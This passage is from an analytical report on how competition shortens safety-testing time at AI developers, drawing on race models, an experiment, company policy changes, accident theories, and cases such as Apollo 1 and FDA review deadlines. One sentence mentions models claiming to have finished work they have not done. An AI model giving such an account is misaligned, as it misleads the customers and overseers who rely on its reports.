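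- If it keeps 53%, the gain is about $18 million, and both firms test first.

Choi and colleagues call the 55% case a race driven by the fear of missing out. Leading developers overtook each other every few months in 2026, so a single early launch may well bring only a modest advantage. If so, a reliable sign that its rival would also wait might be enough to persuade a developer to wait.

Firms can also wait for a less admirable reason, which is to let a rival take the risk first. When their models are much alike and testing is imprecise, a firm can hold back, see whether a rival's model causes harm, and then decide whether to launch its own. Too few firms may then launch early, even judged only by the firms' combined profits. As the chance that a model is unsafe rises, firms go from rushing to waiting for one another, and finally none launches early. A rush is therefore most likely when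 a launch looks only moderately dangerous, as most launches of new AI models probably have to their developers.

### An experiment with paired players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

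The player who had gone farther won 100 units of game money, compared with at most 2.4 for a single round. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

The data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. Participants who liked risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely than others to choose Unsafe. A third group, with a maximum risk of 10%, joined later, and the paper is inconsistent about whether this group took more or fewer risks than the other two.

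Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that people responded to their opponents. Among participants who had just chosen Safe in a race of roughly average closeness, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That increase would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. The relationship was weaker, and fell just short of statistical significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand.

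The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the relationship was slightly reversed. The rules also encouraged losing players to gamble, since only a winner or a tied player could suffer the setback.

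Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Unsafe development also paid more in each round whatever the opponent did, so some participants may have chosen it just for the money. The participants were not executives with safety staff and a reputation to protect. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that one company's haste encourages another's, but little to the idea that the company in second place is more dangerous.

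### Rivals in company decisions

AI developers' own documents are evidence that rivals matter to them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards its most dangerous models need. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

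The clause concerns safeguards rather than testing time, and its conditions limit what OpenAI can do under it. But it still makes OpenAI's safety requirements depend partly on what its least careful serious rival does. OpenAI's older Charter took nearly the opposite approach. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the Charter's promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. That promise covers a special situation near the end of a race and gives no guidance on ordinary launches.

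Anthropic's earlier policy required it to hold back more capable models until matching safeguards were ready, even if no other developer did the same. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause on its own, arguing that one careful developer's pause would not make the world safer if less careful ones carried on. Gan's model only partly supports this argument. In the model, if one of three developers nearly stops, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a much smaller reduction than under a common rule but still well worth having. However, that developer gives up most of its chance at the prize.

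The change was part of a wider trend. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for a Future of Life Institute index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at specified levels of danger. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and several of the seven reviewers share its concern, so they may have judged the changes harshly. It also isn't certain that rivals caused the changes, although Anthropic itself gave that reason.

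Rivals also affect what companies work on and how fast. In early December 2025, a few weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, only 29 days after GPT-5.1. It must have done most of the training before the memo, so the memo could have hurried only the last stage, when final safety tests take place. It is unknown whether those tests suffered.

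In August 2026 Altman told Time magazine that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in both products and research. *OpenAI 的中场战事* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese summary of Time's cover story *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026), describes the company's response after Anthropic had won over programmers and business customers. OpenAI cut back its video generator Sora, a partnership with Disney and its own web browser, and moved their compute and staff to its programming tool, Codex. The compute came from other products, so this case does not show that OpenAI took anything away from safety. A company that is behind can still decide to slow down. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing its development and releases that same month over security concerns.

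These cases are better evidence for the last premise than launch dates that fall close together, because a policy that mentions rivals, or a memo prompted by one, shows that managers had competitors in mind. But the cases don't directly link competition to the time allowed for testing. The closest evidence of such a link is Amodei's remark that delaying Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "painful" because of the competition, and he allowed that delay.

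### Other reasons to hurry

Even a company without rivals may want to launch early. Suppose the invented example had one firm rather than two, and an unsafe model would cost it $2 billion instead of $2.5 billion. The firm would expect to earn $100 million by launching without a test, so it would not wait. Choi and colleagues conclude that a monopolist will launch at the right time for society only if the damages it must pay are set correctly.

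Planned share sales also create deadlines. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, while OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* that Altman wanted to deal with safety concerns while the company was still private, so that it could make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. But by December, OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets, and executives told staff to treat revenue growth as their "North Star" before the listing. Altman's explanation suggests that he expected public shareholders to make a safety delay harder, but preparing for the listing was already pushing the company toward faster growth.

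Investors' money can also speed up the whole field. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI, or AI with roughly human-level general abilities. In the model, when the market is large enough, firms race even though they would expect to be worse off if they succeeded. Although a developer can use its billions to hire more testers, plentiful money may therefore be one of the causes of scarce time, since rivals can use their own billions to finish their next models sooner.

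Customers give developers reasons both to hurry and to take care. Mills notes that developers have to keep them from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. Customers also complain about models they can't trust. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that such complaints push companies to fix faults and that one company's fix puts pressure on the others. This pressure works best for faults that customers notice, such as a model claiming to have finished work it has not done. Few customers would notice whether a developer had spent one week or four checking that its model could not help build a biological weapon.

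Some of the haste comes from people who want to be first. Researchers may want credit for a discovery, and founders may believe that their company should be the one to build powerful AI. Politicians encourage this too. In September 2026 President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and said that he would not slow the technology down. The desire to be first depends on having rivals, and an agreement among American companies would not remove any foreign ones.

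One way to separate these causes is to ask how a developer's launch date would change if every rival agreed to wait an extra month. The answers below are judgments, since nobody has been able to run that test for each cause.

| Cause of haste | Would it ease if all rivals waited? |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing customers to a better model | Mostly |
| Wish to be first | Mostly, if foreign rivals waited too |
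| Investors who expect steady improvement | Partly, since they compare companies with each other |
| A planned share sale | Little, unless the company moves the date |
| Payments due for compute | Little |
| Revenue from the new model itself | No |

A common delay would therefore relieve much of the pressure but not all of it. The fall in OpenAI's testing times between GPT-4 and o3 is some evidence for this. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, no rival had released a comparable model. By the time it tested o3, it had several close competitors, but it also had far more customers, larger bills and better-prepared testers, so the comparison can't show how much of the change was due to competition.

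Antitrust law would be an obstacle for developers that wanted to delay new models together. It forbids competitors to restrict output or divide up a market, and an agreement to delay could look like either. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if they would probably win. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Without such guidance, a manager may have to decide alone whether to wait another month, even knowing that all the companies would be better off waiting.

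## Whether theories of accidents under cost pressure carry over

The best-known theories of industrial accidents mostly still apply when an organization is short of time rather than money. Researchers developed them by studying factories, ships and power plants that had to watch their costs, but several also wrote about schedules and overwork. So cost-cutting only partly explains how organizations in the classic cases lost their slack, and the theories may well apply to rich AI developers. Time pressure changes the remedies and warning signs more than it changes the explanations of why accidents happen.

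### Drift toward the boundary of safe operation

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades, described work in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) as movement within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push for lower cost, and staff look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both pressures tend to move work toward the safety boundary, which people may cross without seeing it.

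Several layers of protection make that boundary harder to see. If a plant has four safeguards and the staff neglect one, no accident happens that day. Each department also relies on safeguards that other departments may be neglecting. If four independent safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous faults, one fault in 10,000 gets past all of them. If every department relaxes a little and each safeguard misses 30%, 81 in 10,000 get through.

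Rasmussen attributed this decay to pressure for cost-effectiveness, and *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* likewise attributes drift to the wish to minimize individual effort and organizational cost. But Rasmussen also included time pressure from operations managers in his chart of what caused the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise to capsize off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, along with excess passengers and a changed docking procedure. He also noted that operators often break formal rules for sensible reasons, given their workload and the time they have.

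For an AI developer, the date of a rival's release takes the place of the model's boundary of economic failure. A company with $100 billion in the bank can be far from bankruptcy but only a week from that date. Its managers then push for speed, and the safeguards decay in the same way. The people who test an AI model and the people who build its filters may each rely on the other group's work to catch what they miss.

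Money weakens the push toward less effort, because a rich company can hire more testers, leaving each with less to do and less reason to take shortcuts. But hiring helps only with work that can be divided among people, and it doesn't reduce the managers' push for speed.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people adapt to them, as with radar and antilock car brakes. He preferred to make the safety boundary visible and let people practice working near it. An AI developer could make the boundary visible by stating in advance which tests must be complete before a launch, so that everyone can see when a shorter schedule would cross it.

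### The law of stretched systems

David Woods, who studies how organizations cope with surprises, turned a similar observation into a general law, which he calls the law of stretched systems. According to the summary of a 2025 interview in Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15*, the law is that leaders rarely use a new capability to lighten the workload or create a buffer, and instead use it to get more out of the system.

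Woods's law doesn't require a shortage of money. If anything, it fits rich companies better, since they acquire new capabilities more often. In the invented example of the 14-day deadline, AI agents shortened the testing cycles by six days. The developer could keep those days as schedule margin, but Woods's law predicts that it will launch six days earlier or use the time to test another model. Similarly, a company that doubles its testers and then releases twice as many models has a larger safety department but no more slack.

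The law includes no estimate of how much of a gain disappears, and that amount matters a great deal when deciding whether to pay for one. In Gan's model, faster racing canceled only about a quarter of the benefit of extra safety compute. If real companies behaved like that, new safety capacity would still be well worth buying, but the case for it would be much weaker if they used up the whole gain.

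### The capability trap

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), two management researchers used more than a dozen case studies, in industries from chemicals to telecommunications, to study why programs to improve how companies work so often fail. A team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, which is how much it gets done in an hour. Capability decays unless people spend time maintaining and improving it.

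A team that falls behind can free up hours by skipping maintenance, training or documentation. Output rises immediately because capability takes a while to decay. When capability does decay, the team falls behind again and skips even more of this work. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

Theories of accidents under cost pressure assume that most organizations are reluctant to hire people or buy equipment, so managers must get more out of the staff they have. That assumption fails for a rich AI developer. To see how far being able to spend helps, suppose a team has 100 staff-days for each new model and runs one test per staff-day. Its tests and tools lose 20% of their usefulness with every new model, and 20 staff-days of improvement work exactly make up the loss.

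| Release | 80 staff-days on tests, 20 on improvement | All 100 on tests | Staff doubled, all 200 on tests | 100 on tests, 20 extra reserved for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 tests | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 64 | 128 | 100 |
| 4 | 80 | 51 | 102 | 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 41 | 82 | 100 |
| 6 | 80 | 33 | 66 | 100 |

If the company doubles the staff but puts everyone on urgent work, the team does very well at first but is worse off than the original team by the sixth release. Adding only 20 staff-days works better from the fifth release on, as long as nobody takes them for the next launch. So money can get a company out of the trap, but only if managers keep the added staff time off urgent work.

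At the chemical company DuPont, cost cuts started a maintenance problem that higher spending didn't fix. After the 1973 oil crisis, companies across the chemical industry cut costs by reducing planned maintenance. Machines broke down more often, and mechanics then had to spend their time on repairs instead of planned maintenance. In 1991 DuPont found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry leaders, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time.

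Another company in the study was in a situation closer to that of AI developers. It spent millions on a new product development process, including better design software. At the same time, its managers started many new projects because they expected engineers to become more productive. Engineers said they never had time to take the training courses, and one hoped to work someday on a project that used the new process. This also illustrates Woods's law, since the managers committed the expected productivity gain to new projects before it had been achieved.

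Getting out of the trap makes things worse for a while. When a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, changed its approach to maintenance, its costs for that work rose by 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. A rich company can easily afford a temporary rise in costs, but it may be less willing to accept a temporary loss of output. At an AI developer, testers who are building better tools are not testing the model that is about to launch.

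Repenning and Sterman put the wait at a few months for simple processes and several years for complicated ones such as product development. If a new testing method takes a year to produce benefits and a developer releases a leading model every eight weeks, it will release six models in the meantime. Improvements also lose their value sooner where products and staff change quickly, as they do at AI developers.

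*The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, extends the idea to American health care and the deadly collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minnesota. The trap is therefore not limited to factories, though the abstract only suggests these cases and does not test the theory on them.

### Time to respond and time to study

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Four failures interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, though operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Perrow argued that such accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) describes tightly coupled processes as inherently time-dependent. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists other signs of tight coupling: steps must follow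 a fixed order, delays are impossible, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

The time in this theory is response time, which people have to understand and stop a problem while a system is running. The testing window is study time, which people have to learn about a system before its use. A developer can have plenty of one and little of the other:

- An AI agent that can change thousands of files in an hour leaves its supervisors little response time, even if the developer tested it for a year.
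- A chatbot that the developer offers to 100 pilot users and can switch off at any moment leaves a good deal of response time, even after a week of testing.

Competition directly shortens study time. It shortens response time only if developers also cut back monitoring or give their models more freedom to keep up. Study itself can require a quick response, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Money can buy time to respond more easily than time to study. Companies often choose tight coupling because it is efficient, and Perrow mentions Canadian reactors that are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that air traffic controllers keep planes well apart so that they can correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. A rich AI developer can similarly afford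 to make its model ask for approval before risky actions, or to pay people to watch it around the clock.

Some purchases make the shortage of study time worse, though. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Every added safeguard can interact with the rest of the system, and somebody has to study how. Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow overlooks other ways to improve safety, such as removing a hazard or simplifying the design. A developer short of time but not money would do well to prefer those, because a simpler system takes less time to understand.

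Perrow's theory of normal accidents doesn't depend on scarce money or a hurried launch. In his purest cases, nobody was under production pressure and nobody made a serious mistake. But he adds that production pressure causes more small failures, which have more chances to interact. He doesn't count Bhopal as a normal accident, because the people involved made large, avoidable mistakes. An accident that resulted from a short testing window would be closer to Bhopal, since pressure would have led people to omit precautions they knew about.

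One of his examples is a profitable reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. It found that it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by judging risks well, so it expanded its financial staff and cut the number of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors no longer had time to investigate properly, and the company encouraged them to accept overly risky properties. They were short of time because managers chose to spend the money elsewhere, much as managers at an AI developer can leave a safety team short of chips.

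### What high-reliability organizations could afford

A rival group of researchers asked why some dangerous operations have so few accidents. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and others studied US air traffic control and aircraft carriers in the late 1980s, and the group later studied a nuclear plant. They emphasized training, learning from errors, backup systems, and agreement that safety and performance both matter.

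These organizations had two advantages that AI developers often lack. The first was that they could wait. Dulac and colleagues note that the researchers visited the carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert planes and cancel flights in bad weather. In wartime a carrier may have a larger budget but has to operate quickly, which resembles the change from scarce money to scarce time at well-funded AI developers. Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war. They mention the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner, but that case is weak evidence about flight operations on carriers.

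The other advantage was a stable technology that the staff understood almost completely. AI developers understand their systems much less well, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, were unreliable. NASA's space shuttle was a similar case. At any time, more than 3,000 of its more than 4,000 critical components had waivers that allowed flights despite unresolved problems. Better discipline can keep a well-understood system safe, but it can't replace missing knowledge, which takes time to gain.

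The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California shows that an organization can stop work even when stopping is very expensive. La Porte and Thomas (1993), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, describe how radiation safety staff could halt refueling immediately, with no appeal, until the plant had resolved a problem. Each of the two reactors earned about $2.4 million a day when running, so a three-week delay to one could cost roughly $50 million.

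Delay cost Diablo Canyon money at a steady rate, and the plant could presumably resume selling electricity when it restarted. It also had a federal regulator that could fine it heavily or shut it down. An AI developer that stops may lose customers to a better model before it resumes, and no regulator makes its rivals stop as well. La Porte and Thomas chose a plant that was running well and warn that it may not be typical. Still, granting authority to stop work takes almost no resources, and an AI developer could give its testers the same authority.

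Schulman, in his work on a nuclear plant, described a less obvious kind of slack that he called conceptual slack, meaning that people in the organization hold different views of how their technology works. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) took up the idea in *Organizing for High Reliability*. Conceptual slack helps because someone with a different theory may recognize a danger that everyone else has explained away.

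A well-funded developer can hire people who disagree, but those people need time to make their case, and others need time to check it. A manager with a launch two days away is likely to settle for the first plausible explanation of a strange result. AI agents may not help much, since thousands of evaluators from one model family may add very little conceptual slack, meaning a range of different views about how a system works and how it could fail.

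### A verdict on each theory

| Theory | Does it need money to be short? | What survives when time is short | What doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift toward the boundary | No, only a steady push and a boundary that is hard to see | Nearly all of it | Part of the push toward less effort, since hiring can relieve it |
| Law of stretched systems | No | All of it | Nothing, but the law gives no rate |
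| Capability trap | Partly, since it assumes a reluctance to hire | The trap, if new staff also do urgent work | The assumption that nobody can pay for a separate improvement team |
| Tight coupling | No | The account of accidents in running systems | It was never an explanation of short testing windows |
| High reliability | No, but it assumes freedom to delay | Authority to stop work, and the value of differing views | The assumption of a stable, well-understood technology |

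None of the five theories depends entirely on scarce money, but the time pressure they describe often has a financial motive. DuPont's mechanics ran out of time after the industry cut costs, and investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident cited both budget and schedule pressure. The claim about AI developers is that their testers can be short of time even though nobody has cut a budget. The way a shortage of time then weakens safeguards is largely the same.

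### What changes when money is plentiful

A bigger budget is no longer enough to fix the problem, so a safety department that asks for money should also ask who may reassign the staff it hires and who may move the deadline.

Rich companies can also dilute their experience by hiring quickly. Perrow describes petrochemical plants that saved money by giving their riskiest work to contractors with inexperienced, poorly trained employees. An AI developer could end up with less experienced staff by growing. Suppose it has 20 testers with an average of three years' experience and hires 20 beginners. The average falls to a year and a half. If each beginner takes up five hours of a veteran's 40-hour week, the veterans also lose an eighth of their time, in addition to the time lost to coordination that Brooks's law describes. The company then has twice as many testers, but a smaller share of them would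 recognize an odd result.

The familiar warning signs may also be missing. An inspector at Bhopal could have seen that the refrigeration was off. An AI developer can have new equipment, a growing safety department and no overdue repairs, and still launch with important questions unanswered. Useful signs would be planned tests left unfinished, fixes that were never retested, safety reports published after launch, and benchmarks still in use after models had begun to solve nearly every problem in them. Keeping outdated benchmarks is a form of deferred maintenance that an inspection of equipment would not reveal.

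Managers may also misread the signs of a problem. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more hours of work a week from each employee. The employees find two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that people had been slacking. Similarly, an executive who cuts a testing window from four weeks to two and still gets a report on time may conclude that two weeks was always enough. Staff sometimes hide problems too. At one company, engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed faults in the hope that someone else would have to admit to one first.

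Outside inspectors can miss signs of danger. Eight months after Bhopal, an accident occurred at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that US safety inspectors had recently declared very safe. Afterward, they called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. If inspectors can miss the signs at a chemical plant, they could more easily miss a shortage of time, which shows mainly in a company's schedule.

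Finally, time pressure comes from outside the company, as cost pressure did in Rasmussen's account, which blamed it on an aggressive, competitive environment. But a company can do less about time pressure on its own. A rich company can restore a maintenance budget it has cut and would hardly notice the expense, but if it postpones a launch, it can't stop a rival from going ahead.

Relief may then have to come from regulators, who are also short of time. Rasmussen reported that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules. An AI developer that released a leading model every eight weeks would release 39 to 65 models in that time. He described a shift toward general duties, which state what a company must achieve and let it work out the details. Such duties stay useful when the technology changes, but people racing toward a launch then have to decide what the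 duties require.

### Whether cost and schedule are one pressure

A skeptic can reply that time pressure and cost pressure belong together. On this view, production pressure is any push to deliver more, sooner or more cheaply, and skipping the last check does the same damage whether the company lacked the staff or the time to run it. Repenning and Sterman write of "cost and schedule pressures" together, because both drew resources away from improvement in the companies they studied.

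The reply is persuasive as an account of how safeguards weaken. It is much less helpful to someone who has to choose a remedy. If there is really only one pressure, relief from either side should ease all of its effects. If there are two, money should mostly cure shortages of staff and equipment, and extra days should mostly cure shortages of time. The two views lead to different predictions:

| Change at a developer | If there is one pressure | If there are two |
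|---|---|---|
| The safety budget doubles and the launch date stays | Fewer tests of every kind go unfinished | Tests that can run side by side get done, but the last repair and retest still do not |
| A large investment arrives and rivals remain as close as before | Testing windows get longer | Testing windows stay about as short |
| The nearest rival postpones its model by a month and budgets stay the same | Testing windows get longer and safety teams get more staff and chips | Testing windows get longer, but shortages of staff and chips remain |

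Some evidence bears on the second row. Anthropic's testers were short of time before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the spring of 2026 the company had far more money, yet its assessments of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still mentioned time pressure. This favors the view that there are two pressures rather than one. A skeptic could answer that investors demanded faster growth in return for their money, so total production pressure never fell.

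The first row would provide a cleaner test, because a company can raise its safety budget without taking on new investors. Outsiders would need to know how much a developer spent on safety testing, which planned tests it left unfinished before each launch, and whether more money would have let it finish them by the launch date.

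## Studies and accidents where money was ample and time was short

A researcher could settle whether cost pressure and time pressure are separate only by changing one and holding the other constant. Nobody has done this at an AI developer, but research in other fields comes close. Structural biologists finished contested projects sooner and did worse work on them, even with slightly larger teams. Studies of airlines and workplaces suggest that a shortage of money also makes accidents more likely. The evidence from drug reviews and software projects is mixed, and the Apollo 1 fire is a single accident with several causes.

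### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, a cabin fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee as they rehearsed a countdown in their spacecraft on top of an unfueled rocket at Cape Kennedy, Florida. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire. The inner hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut, and even in good conditions the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out.

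NASA was about as well funded as it has ever been. Its budget had peaked in 1966 at nearly $6 billion, more than 4% of federal spending. But it was short of time, because President Kennedy had set a goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and the Soviet Union seemed to be trying to get there first. The crew was due to fly on February 21, less than four weeks after the rehearsal.

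A review board appointed by NASA reported in April 1967 that it could not identify what had started the fire but thought an electrical arc most likely. It blamed the disaster on a combination of conditions: a sealed cabin full of oxygen, a great deal of combustible material, vulnerable wiring, vulnerable pipes carrying a flammable coolant, and poor provision for escape and rescue.

Some of the board's findings suggest haste. The contractor, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out, and engineers issued another 623 after delivery. On the evening before the rehearsal, staff received 209 pages of changes to the test procedure, and four more the next morning. The board concluded that these changes had not contributed to the accident, but that they came too late for staff to become familiar with the procedure.

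Haste explains the most important mistake, the use of pure oxygen, less well. Engineers had chosen it years earlier, partly because it kept the cabin simple and light, and NASA had used it in its Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without losing a crew. The people responsible did not classify the rehearsal as hazardous. With another month, they would probably have completed more engineering orders, but they might still not have questioned the oxygen. After the accident, NASA's engineers set test fires in a full-scale mock-up of the cabin. They could have done so earlier if anyone had thought it worth the time, so the schedule may have mattered mainly by discouraging people from asking questions outside their assigned work.

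Money was not entirely irrelevant either. In 1965 a NASA review had criticized North American for overspending as well as for delays.

NASA had more time than its schedule suggested. It flew no crews for about 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire and still landed two astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. Some of that delay mattered little because the lunar lander was late anyway. Managers in early 1967 could not know how close the Soviet Union was to a Moon landing, but they seem to have overestimated how much a few months of extra safety work would set them back.

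### Drug reviews with more staff and less time

In 1992 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more money but less time to decide whether companies could sell new drugs in the United States. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay fees that the agency uses to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA, which had previously faced no deadline, had to complete nine in ten reviews on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant advance on existing treatments, and 12 months for standard drugs. A 1997 law cut the deadline for standard drugs to ten months. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

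Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found signs that the fees had not protected the quality of reviewers' work, which suggests that reviewers had lacked more than staff. The odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high if the FDA had approved it in the two months before its deadline. Such withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the analysis.

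Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with data from a longer period. They first used 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, for each month of a review, how likely the agency was to approve a drug still under review. After 1992, priority drugs were about eight times as likely to win approval in month six, when the deadline fell, as in month four. By month eight the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Once the FDA has missed a deadline, an approval no longer counts toward its yearly target, so the agency has less reason to hurry.

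The pattern for standard drugs is even more convincing because the peak in approvals moved when the deadline did. Approvals bunched in month 12 under the 1992 law and in month 10 after the 1997 law, and neither peak existed before the deadlines.

The evidence on safety comes from a smaller sample of 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The probabilities rise by less than these ratios. If 10% of drugs approved at other times later received a black-box warning, about 27% of those approved just before a deadline would. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, about 12% of those approved just before a deadline would be.

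Reviewers may approve the easy cases early, leaving the doubtful drugs waiting near a deadline. To account for this, Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. They also compared these drugs with ones that the FDA had approved after a similar length of review before 1992, when no deadline existed, and got similar results. Their data on advisory committees, the FDA's panels of outside experts, suggested that deadlines reduce the time for the last stage of a review, when staff decide how to word warnings and manage risks. Testers at an AI developer are similarly short of time for the last repair and retest.

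Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected the data and added such variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was one of the FDA officials who had criticized the 2008 paper, so he was defending his agency's record, but that doesn't make the corrections wrong. With so few withdrawals, reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the result. It is therefore well established that deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals, but not that they made the drugs less safe.

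Later work supports the suspicion that hurried approvals are worse. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals surge at the end of each month, before major national holidays, and in December. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths, and the link was strongest for drugs approved most quickly.

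These informal deadlines separate time pressure from financial pressure better than the American law does, because an FDA office that missed its legal targets put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. Cohen and colleagues found the year-end surges in approvals even where regulators had no explicit quota, bonus or fiscal year-end to meet. They suggest that officials wanted to reach an internal target by a date that felt like an ending. But the study was observational, and the drugs approved in December may have differed in other ways.

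FDA reviewers can also meet their deadline by rejecting an application, which returns the work to the company. AI testers who run out of time usually have no power to reject the model.

### A race among structural biologists

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins by growing protein crystals, firing X-rays at them, and building a model that fits the resulting pattern. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this field to study whether competition lowers quality, because its public database records when researchers collected their data and when they submitted their results. The database also scores every structure on objective measures, such as how much detail the X-ray data show and how well the model fits data the researchers set aside.

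They analyzed 20,434 first-of-their-kind structures. For each, they predicted how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts a researcher could have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They called this prediction the project's potential. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

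- High-potential projects were about 60% more likely to end in a race in which two teams were working on the same protein at once.
- Researchers finished them about two and a half months sooner, a reduction of 11%.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

On average, the most promising structures had about 4.75 authors and the least promising 4.5, and the papers about them had 7.5 and 6.5 authors respectively. Teams therefore put somewhat more labor into the projects on which they did worse work, as one would expect if time were the limit and extra staff could only partly make up for it. However, the number of authors is a crude measure of resources, and an ordinary university laboratory is not rich.

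The effect on quality shrank by only a tenth when Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty. So even if important proteins are harder to work on, that seems to explain little of the effect. Individual lead scientists also did lower-quality work on their high-potential projects than on their others, so careless researchers choosing the important proteins can't explain the whole result.

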